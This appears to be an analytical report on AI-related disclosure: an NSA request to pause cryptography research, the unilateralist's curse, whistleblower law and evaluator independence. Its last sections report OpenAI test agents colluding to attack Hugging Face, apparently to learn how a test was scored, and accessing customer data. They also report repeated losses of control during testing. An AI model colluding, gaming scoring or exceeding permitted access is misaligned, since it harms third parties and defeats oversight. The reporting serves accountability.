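*NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) relays a *New York Times* account that the NSA's request went beyond withholding findings. The agency reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to stop their cryptography research and leave any further work to a small team that coordinated with it.

Reuters' unnamed sources said that Google had also paused, in November, and that Anthropic had been waiting since October. They described proposals that would go further:

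- people doing sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry would need US security clearances
- the NSA would see significant findings first
- companies would limit customers' ability to search for weaknesses with AI

Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal rules, or who would enforce them. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies agreed to the pause. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied a pause. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) reported in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the agency was disputing the accounts. The agency could have asked for a pause on one subject without slowing AI in general.

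### What the partial disclosure achieved

The warning made large organisations move faster without any of them having to publish an attack. Paoletto's *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* reports that eight technology companies, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, backed the government's call the day it came out. Google and Mozilla sped up their own plans. Anthropic and OpenAI brought theirs forward from several years away to the first half of 2027, and NIST promised a faster timetable for retiring the old standards.

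But the announcement also caused alarm. Reuters reports that it triggered a sharp fall in the price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography. Tsai quotes a report that the owners of four wallets untouched for nearly 17 years moved 50 bitcoins from each to a safer type of address. Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that some experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still advised businesses to change algorithms quickly.

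Soghoian is worried because he expects frightened organisations to attempt an upgrade on the scale of the Y2K work, without the years of planning and testing. A rushed replacement costs more and can take important systems offline. An organisation that knew which method was weak could replace that one first and take more care over the others.

People still guessed which method it was, despite the agencies' silence. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said his company had received a briefing, and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography were affected. Valsorda compared the methods the NSA rejected in its guidance with those it tolerated, and concluded that common 256-bit elliptic curves were probably broken or much weaker than experts had thought. He also inferred that the attack needs only ordinary computers, since nobody had announced a big advance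 in quantum ones. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source that one of these curves was broken, in the cryptographer's technical sense of the word.

If they are right, a skilled attacker learned within two days roughly where to look. Otherwise, defenders may be replacing the wrong systems first. By 4 December, official silence about the name was therefore a poor compromise. The agencies could not tell operators what to remove without giving hints, so they should probably have named the affected methods and withheld only the attack. However, government confirmation would help an attacker more than a guess would, and might persuade a rival laboratory to spend far more on the search.

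### Should the research stop as well?

Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, makes the most prominent argument against a pause in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026). She supports careful disclosure, particularly when defenders need time, and welcomes closer coordination with security agencies, but she opposes slowing discovery itself. People trust a cryptographic system because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, so that trust loses its basis if experts stop trying. She also doubts that a country or a few companies can contain a mathematical discovery. She discloses that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument does not depend on that interest.

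According to VandeHei, intelligence officials feared that China would steal the companies' work and use it to advance its own. Supporters of a pause can argue that it protects against theft better than confidentiality, which does little against a spy inside a company, because nobody can steal an attack that hasn't been developed. They can add that if everyone has already decided to replace the old cryptography, finding another way to break it increases the danger without changing the plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and said that officials were right to decide who sees what, and when.

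The theft argument is a good reason for a short pause while a company secures its models and the government prepares a warning, but a much weaker reason for a long one. Soghoian told Reuters that there is "no way to maintain a monopoly over math", because foreign companies can continue the research. One of Reuters' sources said that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months, which is most of a 90-day lead.

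A general pause would also stop researchers from testing the replacements. The November lattice results concern the standards that everyone is now hurrying to adopt. If these standards have a serious flaw, it is far better to find it before banks and governments have switched. A narrower rule could restrict work on practical attacks against the old systems and encourage attempts to break the new ones, with the results going to outside experts first. The line would be hard to draw, since the same mathematical idea may apply to both.

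The 2026 request, as reported, also offers fewer protections than either precedent. *The Progressive* had a judge, a public order and a right of appeal, and the cryptographers of 1981 kept the final decision. An AI company that receives a private request has none of these formal protections, although it can refuse. Refusing may be risky when the same government can suspend the company's products, as it did with Fable 5. Reuters' sources added that some foreign cryptographers might be barred from reading their own work because it had been classified. That would resemble the theory in the *Progressive* case that information can be secret from the moment it is created. A European state that imposed such a rule would at least have to justify it under Article 10.

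### Who can check the judgement?

The public has to accept that the weaknesses are real, that they pose no immediate threat, and that withholding the details is right. Everyone making these claims has other interests. The companies benefit if their models look powerful and their conduct looks responsible. The NSA protects American systems, but it also breaks codes, and it may be able to exploit a weakness that others have not fixed.

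Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew, though there is no public evidence that it did. If it knew and kept quiet to read other people's messages, the world could have begun this migration earlier and more cheaply. The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal flaws it finds, but Soghoian considers the process biased towards secrecy and thinks it probably doesn't cover attacks on the mathematics itself.

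The missing dates also make the companies' conduct hard to judge. They wrote that they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but outsiders can't tell whether the public warning came weeks or months after the first discovery.

There has been one partial check from abroad. After a briefing from the NSA, Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said that the discovery was new and valid and posed no immediate threat (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). His statement makes it less likely that the weaknesses are imaginary or a publicity stunt. But Britain is a close intelligence ally of the United States, and Whitehouse did not explain how his agency had tested the claim.

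Independent cryptographers would be more convincing. The review group examined the lattice results, but nothing public indicates that it has seen the withheld ones. Soghoian understands that the experts who do know have promised to keep quiet and would risk losing access to more information if they spoke. A panel could still give a verdict without revealing the method if the government agreed in advance to let it publish its view on which methods are affected, whether the attack is practical, and whether the details should stay secret. The committee proposed in 1981 is a useful model because the NSA would have chosen only a minority of its members. A zero-knowledge proof could support some of the technical claims, but it could not settle whether secrecy is wise.

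### What other countries are owed

The affected cryptography protects people worldwide, most of whom cannot vote in the United States. Other governments have to find and pay to replace the old methods in their own hospitals, banks and identity cards. Britain's agency used its briefing to tell organisations with sensitive data to hurry, while advising most users to take "a measured approach", as Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*. Countries without a briefing had only the public statements.

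They need to know which methods to replace and how urgently, at the same time as American operators do. They do not need the attack itself, and some governments would use it if it were sent to all of them. Publishing what to replace and how urgently would also mean the United States does not have to choose which countries to trust with that information. If it tells only its allies, the others may reasonably suspect that it wants to keep reading their messages in the meantime, and they will have less reason to trust the next standard it recommends.

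## When several people hold the same finding

A court order or an official request keeps a finding secret only if everyone who holds it complies. The order against *The Progressive* did not bind Charles Hansen, and his letter ended the case. Several people often hold the same finding about AI, too. If each of them decides alone whether to publish, the finding will become public even if only the most optimistic of them thinks it should.

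Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for a harmful act to happen too often when any one of several well-meaning people can do it alone. It resembles a problem in auctions, where the bidder with the highest estimate of an item's value wins and has probably paid too much. Neither problem requires anyone to be selfish or biased, because the highest estimate tends to be too high even when the estimates are right on average.

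One example is the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could start an enormously powerful chain reaction. He assumed, correctly, that other scientists were doing similar experiments. At first he vowed to tell nobody, and others may have done the same. When war broke out, he feared a German bomb and confided in colleagues, which by one account set off Britain's atomic bomb project. He later decided that he had overestimated the German threat.

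### The chance that somebody publishes

Let V be the true value of publishing, meaning the good it would do minus the harm. Nobody knows V, so each of N people makes an estimate, which equals V plus a random error. The errors follow a bell curve with an average of zero and a standard deviation of s. Each person publishes if their estimate is above zero.

Suppose V is negative, so everyone ought to keep quiet. A person does so if their error is less than −V, which is too small to lift the estimate above zero. The probability of this is F(−V/s), where F is the standard normal distribution function. The finding stays secret only if all N people keep quiet. If their errors are independent, the probability of that is F(−V/s) multiplied by itself N times, so:

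**chance that at least one person publishes = 1 − F(−V/s)^N**

If V = −1 and s = 1, F(1) is about 0.841, so one person publishes by mistake about 16% of the time. With five people, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.841^5, or 58%, and with ten it is 82%.

The result depends on how large the harm is compared with the errors. If V is −3 and s is still 1, the chance with ten people is only about 1%, because errors that large are rare. If s is also raised to 3, the chance is 82% again. Estimates of the harm from a dangerous finding can easily be wrong by a factor of 100, so even a very harmful publication can look worthwhile to someone.

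The formula also assumes that the errors are independent. If ten people rely on the same flawed study, they may all make the same mistake. In the extreme case they behave like one person, and the chance falls back to 16%. For five people whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, it is about 41% instead of 58%. Shared errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also leave fewer people able to notice when the group is wrong.

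Well-informed people can disagree about a real case. After a team recreated horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, Lewis (2018) asked in *Horsepox synthesis* whether this was an example of the unilateralist's curse, since the work would happen even if only one scientist in 100 chose to do it. DiEuliis, Berger and Gronvall, in *Biosecurity Implications for the Synthesis of Horsepox, an Orthopoxvirus*, expected such work to stay technically difficult even after publication, which would limit misuse by some attackers.

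Experiments also suggest that people act alone too often. *It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments with 1,518 people, including AI researchers and elected policymakers. Participants often imposed a risky event that looked only slightly better than the alternative, even when others might have known more. Fear of sole blame partly offset this when only a few people could act and they knew the stakes were high. This fear might restrain a small team with a weapons-related finding, but probably not a crowd posting jailbreaks online.

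### When anyone can veto

The same arithmetic makes disclosure less likely when everyone has to agree to it. Suppose V = +1, so publishing would do good. Each person approves with probability F(1), or 84%. If any of five people can veto the finding, it is published only when all five approve, which has a probability of 0.841^5, or about 42%. With ten people, the probability is 18%. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution.

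An evaluator's report on an AI model may need approval from the evaluator's own managers, the developer's lawyers, its communications staff, its security team and a government agency. Even if all five are honest, they could block more than half of the reports that are worth publishing by this modest margin. If commercial interest lowers one reviewer's estimate by 1, that reviewer approves only half the time, and the chance of publication drops from 42% to 25%.

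OpenAI held a veto of this kind in June 2026, when its communications and legal team had to approve METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) explained that both sides understood the review as a check for confidential information, and that METR had not changed its conclusions as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust oversight. METR had accepted the same condition for its earlier report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

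Some confidential bug bounties let the developer permanently block researchers from describing a jailbreak, even after it is fixed. These terms bind only the people who sign them, so an outsider who finds the same jailbreak can post the whole prompt, while a specialist in the bounty may need permission even to say that it existed. The public can end up seeing too much dangerous detail while still learning too little about the general problem from the people who understand it best.

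Silence is also harder to interpret when one party can veto disclosure. In *How Do Groups Speak and How Are They Understood?*, Avoyan and Onuchic had pairs of people draw cards and decide whether to show them to a third person, who then guessed what each card was worth. When a pair showed nothing, the third person was more suspicious if either member could have revealed the cards alone than if both had to agree. A developer with a veto may benefit from this, because readers don't know whether a silent evaluator found nothing alarming or wasn't allowed to report what it found.

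Rules like SecureBio's, which let a developer request the removal of trade secrets but not of unfavourable findings, avoid giving it a veto.

### Three remedies

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who act for the common good should become less willing to publish or block a finding alone, by just enough to cancel the bias. An overcautious reviewer should therefore veto less often, just as an optimistic finder should publish less often.

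The table applies the model to five people with independent errors and a spread of 1.

| Rule | Harmful finding comes out (V = −1) | Worthwhile finding comes out (V = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can publish | 58% | Over 99% |
| Anyone can veto | Under 1% | 42% |
| One person decides for everyone | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| All five act on their average estimate | 1% | 99% |

#### Deliberating together

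Pooling what everyone knows gives the best results in the table. *Rational Groupthink* (2014) supports this by proving that, when people keep receiving new evidence, a small group that shares its evidence will eventually make fewer mistakes than a group of any size whose members see only one another's actions.

A finder may not know who else has the finding, and asking can give it away. If she writes to ten researchers to ask whether they have also found a way round a certain model's filters, those who hadn't may start looking. She can instead begin with a general description, or go through a coordinator who already receives such reports. She can also show the evidence to a few vetted people under agreed terms, like those in Navaie's scheme, though people with the same facts may still disagree.

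#### Accounting for the others' silence

A finder who can't contact the others can still allow for them by requiring a higher estimate of V before she publishes. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best threshold when V is equally likely to be positive or negative, with a spread of 1, and everyone follows the same rule. The threshold is 0.54 for two people and 1 for four, instead of zero. With four people, raising the threshold from zero to 1 cuts the chance of a finding with V = −1 being published from 50% to 9%, while a finding with V = +1 is still published 94% of the time.

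The threshold is higher because her decision matters only if nobody else publishes. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a game-theory essay, illustrates this with scientists deciding whether to write a dangerous paper. Suppose there are five scientists, each is right 75% of the time, and the paper was equally likely beforehand to be good or bad. If one thinks it would do good and the other four are silent because they each judged it harmful, the chance that she is right is only 3.6%.

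But if all five reason this way, they all stay silent whatever they think, and nobody can learn anything about the paper from their silence. The essay's solution is for people with a favourable view to publish only some of the time, with a probability that falls as the group grows. Even a very large group can still wrongly publish or wrongly withhold the paper under this rule, and a majority vote does far better.

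In practice, she also doesn't know how many others have the finding, or whether people are silent because they oppose disclosure or because they never found it. Her restraint achieves little if the others don't share it. If nine other people each act on their own estimate of a finding with V = −1, there is a 79% chance that it is disclosed even if she says nothing.

#### Deferring to a group decision

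People can also keep their own opinions but let a law, an institution or a vote decide what they do. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. The pause lasted until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 produced guidelines for resuming the research. People who hold a secret method cannot discuss its danger openly the way those scientists could. National laws also have limited reach, because the most permissive country can decide for the rest.

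Voting cancels out individual errors but not a shared conflict of interest. Suppose five employees of one company all undervalue publication by 1.5, perhaps because they own its shares. One of them deciding alone would release a finding with V = +1 about 31% of the time. A majority vote would release it only 17% of the time, because voting makes the group follow its shared bias more reliably.

### Who should sit on a review panel

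A panel limited to people who already hold the finding is easy to define, but it leaves out almost everyone the finding could hurt. Bostrom and colleagues add that such a panel may lean towards action, because people who thought the work was a bad idea never acquired the ability to do it. If two AI companies look for ways to break encryption and a third refuses on principle, the third would have no vote on whether to publish.

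Adding outsiders creates another problem, described in an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013). Outsiders can't judge a secret they haven't seen, and telling all of them would amount to publishing it. The holders could instead imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret, but people are likely to imagine voters who agree with them. A small panel that includes some outsiders bound to confidentiality is more reliable.

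These outsiders need some independence from the people whose work they judge. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, notes that scientists who made flu viruses more dangerous defended the work partly by citing reviews from researchers whose priorities closely matched their own. Financial independence may not be enough. METR acknowledges that its need for good relationships with AI companies affected its *Frontier Risk Report*. For example, it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. Reviewers who hope for access to the next model have a similar reason to soften their criticism.

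For a jailbreak that yields biological instructions, a sensible panel would include a biologist, a specialist in AI safeguards, someone who knows what attackers can do, and someone who represents the public. The developer should give evidence about the fix but not vote. Bostrom and colleagues also suggest excluding anyone who intends to publish the finding regardless of the panel's decision, since it may be unfair to let that person influence a decision that binds only the others.

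The members should write down their estimates before they meet, so that they don't just adopt the first speaker's view. One comment on *The Unilateralist’s Curse Is Mostly Good*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a population in which 90% take their opinion from the same guru. Their agreement is little better evidence than the guru's opinion alone. A panel of former colleagues from one laboratory could have this problem, even if none of them has a financial interest.

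Majority rule is the obvious choice for a panel because a veto can suppress many worthwhile findings. But if members fear blame for their own votes, each may take the safe position and hope that the others do the right thing. Breitmoser and Valasek (2017) argue that a consensus rule can then work better by making all members equally responsible, although earlier research found unanimity a poor way to combine information. Keeping individual votes confidential might reduce the fear without giving every member a veto. The panel should still publish the split, as the board in the H5N1 case did, because readers learn much more from a 12 to 6 vote than from "the panel approved publication".

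### Objections to conformity

Dissenters have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues concede in the 2013 version of their paper that the principle seems to imply Galileo should have obeyed the Church. Both versions discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers even though most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. They reply that people may remember lone actors' successes better than their failures. They also suggest that the curse may have done some good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. If that deference persists, removing only the curse could make decisions worse.

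*The Unilateralist's Curse Is Mostly Good* argues that people already hesitate to act alone because of loyalty, lawsuits, lost promotions and the wish to fit in, so a general rule of conformity would add to an already heavy burden. The essay accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for caution, but argues that the case for caution should rest on the specific harm rather than a general suspicion of acting alone.

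This objection is persuasive for an employee who could lose her job, but much less so for an anonymous jailbreaker, who risks little and may gain followers. Armstrong argues that a chemist who finds a promising drug molecule with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials can catch such problems, but that the curse matters most where there are no later checks, as with new technologies, weak regulation and rare disasters. Publishing a weapons method online fits this description well, since nobody can test it for side effects afterwards.

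Conformity also risks helping powerful groups. The 2013 version gives the example of a criminal cartel, which society would prefer to see fall apart through its members acting alone. Managers who have agreed to hide a bad test result are similar, and an employee who defers to them is not serving the common good.

### When a lone discloser is justified

The silence of others who have the finding is a reason to keep quiet only if they considered disclosing it and were free to do so. If they all signed the same confidentiality agreement or would lose money by speaking, their silence is very weak evidence that publication would be harmful. Another commenter on LessWrong points out that most of the people who could have leaked the Pentagon Papers were involved in what the papers exposed.

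A holder can therefore imagine a vote among informed people who are not bound by a contract and whose income does not depend on the answer. Bostrom and colleagues allow for this wider vote, and it might have favoured Ellsberg. In the case of the employee with two files, customers would almost certainly vote to see the memo about the misleading safety claim. Her colleagues might too if their jobs were safe, but hardly anyone would vote to publish the transcripts.

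This test can mislead her because she conducts it herself. If she overestimates the value of publishing, she will find it easy to believe that everyone who disagrees is afraid or has something to gain. She needs evidence beyond her own impression, such as the text of the agreement, a colleague who privately shares her view, or the opinion of an independent lawyer or expert. If people who are free to speak and have seen the same evidence still advise against publication, she should give their advice much more weight than her colleagues' silence.

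## What employees and outside evaluators may disclose

An employee who believes she is justified in speaking still has to choose whom to tell. Under the Guja criteria, a court weighs that choice afterwards, along with the rest of the case. Whistleblower statutes list the protected recipients and conditions in advance, so she can check most of them before she acts. If she tells someone the statute does not list, she may have no protection, however important the finding is.

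The European Union's main statute is Directive 2019/1937, which protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn of through their work. It covers listed fields such as product safety, consumer protection and data protection. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extended this protection to people who report breaches of that act, with effect from 2 August 2026. Before then, someone who reported such a breach had this protection only if the conduct also broke a rule in one of the listed fields.

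California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Its whistleblower protections cover only employees whose work includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A salesperson who came across an alarming memo would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which covers suspected violations of the law.

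| Whom she tells | EU directive | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Her employer | Protected | Protected if she tells a superior, or a colleague in a similar safety role who can investigate or correct the problem |
| A regulator | Protected, even if she has not reported internally | Protected if she tells the state Attorney General or a federal authority |
| An outside evaluator | Not protected, unless the company uses the evaluator as a reporting channel | Not protected |
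| The press | Protected under certain conditions | Not protected |

### Reporting inside the company

The directive requires companies with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel. They must acknowledge a report within seven days and normally say within a further three months what they have done about it. SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to offer an anonymous channel and send monthly updates to the person who made the report. OpenAI had an anonymous "integrity hotline" before either rule applied to it, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024).

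Both laws protect an employee who turns out to be wrong, as long as she had reasonable grounds for her belief. Her motive doesn't matter under the directive, whereas the Guja criteria include good faith. But the directive only covers reports about a breach of the law, or conduct that defeats the law's purpose. SB 53 also covers lawful conduct, but only if it poses a specific and substantial danger arising from a "catastrophic risk". SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

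In a 2024 open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, current and former employees of AI companies complained that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. SB 53 partly addresses this complaint. Saunders (2024), who had resigned from OpenAI, attached the letter to his testimony to the US Senate.

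Legal protection mostly gives an employee a remedy after retaliation rather than preventing it. In *OpenAI #8*, thezvi relays Leopold Aschenbrenner's account that OpenAI's HR department gave him an official warning for sharing a security memo with the board. This is only his side, but it suggests that an employee should keep a dated record even when reporting to people plainly entitled to know.

### Going to a regulator

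Under the EU Whistleblower Directive, a whistleblower can report directly to a competent authority. For general-purpose AI models, that can be the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises their developers. On 24 November 2025, the AI Office opened an encrypted reporting tool for people with a professional connection to such a developer. They can write in any official EU language, remain anonymous and exchange follow-up messages through a secure inbox. The AI Office accepted reports through the tool for eight months before the directive fully protected the people making them.

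The directive does not override national rules on classified information, and it leaves national security to the member states. The AI Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If a European government classified a cryptographic weakness, an employee could not rely on the directive to reveal it. She could still invoke Article 10 of the Convention, as the Romanian intelligence employee did.

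In California, SB 53 protects reports to the Attorney General or a federal authority, and a developer can't use a confidentiality agreement to forbid them. The law doesn't list the state's Office of Emergency Services as a protected recipient, even though it requires companies to report critical safety incidents to that office. An employee who reports there might be protected under the general whistleblower law, but reporting to the Attorney General is safer.

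### Telling an outside evaluator

An outside evaluator may be the only outsider who can understand a technical finding, but an employee who shares it with one takes a legal risk. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) quotes legal researcher Charlie Bullock, who said that California protects disclosures to the government or within the company, but not to private third parties or the press. He knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety organisations and thought there probably shouldn't be one.

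Bullock's position has some merit. A law that protected disclosure to any self-described safety organisation would let an employee choose a careless or partisan recipient, and the company could not control what happened to its secrets. But a narrower law could protect disclosures to accredited evaluators with secure facilities and a duty of confidentiality.

Under the EU directive, a company may have an outside body run its internal reporting channel. It could appoint an evaluator, and reports to that evaluator would then count as internal. Otherwise, an employee needs permission to disclose findings to an evaluator. If contact with an evaluator is part of her job, the company should tell her in writing which subjects she may discuss and who approves exceptions.

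### Going to the press

Article 15 of the directive protects public disclosure in three situations:

- She has reported to an authority, with or without reporting internally first, and nobody has taken appropriate action in time. An authority normally has three months, or six in justified cases.
- She has reasonable grounds to believe that the breach may be an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, for example because the damage could be irreversible.
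- She has reasonable grounds to believe that reporting to an authority would expose her to retaliation, or would probably not get the breach addressed, for example because someone might destroy the evidence.

A universal jailbreak that produced weapons instructions could plausibly meet the second condition. But the directive excuses breaking confidentiality only if she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was *necessary* to reveal the breach. She would find it hard to show that publishing the prompt was necessary to reveal that a company had hidden the problem.

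SB 53 does not protect employees for talking to the press. An employee can sometimes express a general concern without disclosing confidential information, though her employer may still object. In September 2026, US lawmakers called for new AI rules after an Anthropic researcher said publicly that he feared the technology could escape human control, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026).

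### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require large developers to publish their safety frameworks and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. It contains no whistleblower protection, so employees will depend on the state's general labour law. That law covers reports to a supervisor or public body about a suspected violation of the law or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, but not reports to the press.

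The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, is still a proposal. It would cover employees and independent contractors, and employers could not make them waive its protections. It would protect reports of security lapses, violations of federal law and failures to respond to a substantial and specific danger. The reports would have to go to the employer, federal authorities or Congress, so the bill would not protect someone who went to an outside evaluator or a newspaper.

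### What companies must publish and may redact

Employees have less need to leak information that the law already makes public. SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI take different approaches to public disclosure. The code, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with binding duties under the AI Act.

| | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
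|---|---|---|
| What the public gets | Large developers' safety frameworks, and a report on each new frontier model with a summary of its catastrophic-risk assessment | Summaries of the company's framework and model reports, where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks |
| What the government gets | Reports of critical safety incidents, and summaries of risk from internal use, normally every three months | The full framework and model reports, and reports of serious incidents |
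| What a company may remove from the public version | Details whose removal is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with the law | Details that would undermine safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |
| Who sees the missing text | Nobody as a matter of routine | The AI Office, unless national security law prevents it |

Under SB 53, a company must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers should therefore be able to tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or the public, but the law does not appoint anyone to check the company's explanation. The Attorney General could demand the unredacted text in an investigation, but would first need a reason to suspect something was wrong.

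The AI Office is better placed because it can compare a company's full report with the public summary. Since August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the code does not require it to approve each redaction before publication, and outsiders cannot see how carefully it compares the two versions.

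Independent auditors could fill part of this gap. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois' SB 315 requires large developers to have a third party audit their compliance every year. If those auditors could read the unredacted documents, they could report whether each redaction was justified without revealing what it covered.

SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so an employee's memo exposing such a statement would be evidence of a violation. But the law leaves a gap in what companies must report. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is hurt or killed. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. A company could argue that a serious cyberattack by its own models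 met neither definition.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The agents were supposed to work separately on a cybersecurity evaluation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated with one another. About 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident primarily to a research prototype that the company never intended to release.

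The company said it learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Hugging Face found that the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

#### METR's investigation

OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to examine what the agents had done. Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between late July and mid-August. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them about 1,300 transcripts and invited them back twice after they asked about gaps in the data.

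The agreement covered only the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) lists topics the agreement excluded, including the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, and the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The investigators therefore could not tell the public whether OpenAI should have noticed the attack sooner.

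On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page report and the investigators published a 91-page one, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The investigators had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand, and checking its claims was outside their remit.

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information beyond the scope and terms of the engagement. It allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the investigators' private report contained more than 100. The investigators paraphrased others and marked them as paraphrases. They stated on the first page that OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

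METR admitted that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting investigators, and that this concern had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions, but it stood by its conclusions. Readers can reasonably trust the findings about the agents, which rest on a large body of evidence, but should not take the report as a verdict on OpenAI.

#### Questions about other incidents

In August Representative Greg Casar asked OpenAI to release its logs. His office later published a second letter calling the company's reply "insufficient". On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal asked why OpenAI had not disclosed its agents' use of other websites, including a German site it had apparently known about since June (Senator Blumenthal's office, 2026). The public learned about the German site from independent researchers. According to Nolan, OpenAI has conceded that it needs clearer standards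 for disclosing incidents.

### The dismissals

On 1 October, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was METR's technical contact. Wang was a programme manager on the safety team. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a pattern of misconduct but did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident.

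On 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* denies that they leaked information to the press and gives their own accounts. The next day, OpenAI replied that a "thorough investigation" had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026).

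Nobody disputes that OpenAI dismissed the three, that its stated reason was the handling of sensitive information, or that Korbak's job included dealing with METR, but most of the rest is in dispute.

| Question | OpenAI | The researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Why did OpenAI dismiss them? | They broke its rules and its trust, and safety concerns or speaking out had nothing to do with it | Balesni believes it was for putting safety before the company's near-term interests |
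| Did Korbak's contact with METR matter? | It has not linked the dismissals to METR | He says the company told him, but not in writing, that it was the reason |
| Did Balesni share too much with outsiders? | It has published no details | He kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from what he shared |
| Did Wang misuse an executive's email? | It has published no details | She had access for recruiting, opened a sensitive message by accident and reported it within minutes |
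| Were the rules clear? | Yes | Not during the investigation, when OpenAI was still developing its policies |

The last question is the easiest to check, because OpenAI could publish the relevant policy and its date, and outsiders could then see whether it covered contact with an evaluator during an investigation. They would still need to know what Korbak had shared. Nolan cites a report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure, which could be sensitive for good reasons. She adds that it may have been unrelated to undisclosed incidents.

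The researchers mainly say that they were doing authorised work rather than whistleblowing, so whistleblower law may not help them even if their account is true. California employers can generally dismiss people for any lawful reason or none. Retaliation for a protected internal report would be unlawful, but talking to METR is not a protected disclosure under SB 53. An employee in this position therefore depends heavily on written authorisation, and may still lose her job.

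The dismissals can also discourage people whose own conduct would be lawful. Korbak and colleagues say their former coworkers are now afraid to speak, and have asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. They also asked the company to keep its chief executive's September promise to give independent evaluators ongoing, employee-like access. OpenAI denies abandoning its safety commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

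#### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's Attorney General sued OpenAI, alleging that it had endangered the public and misled people about its safety practices. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to Xinhua, the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

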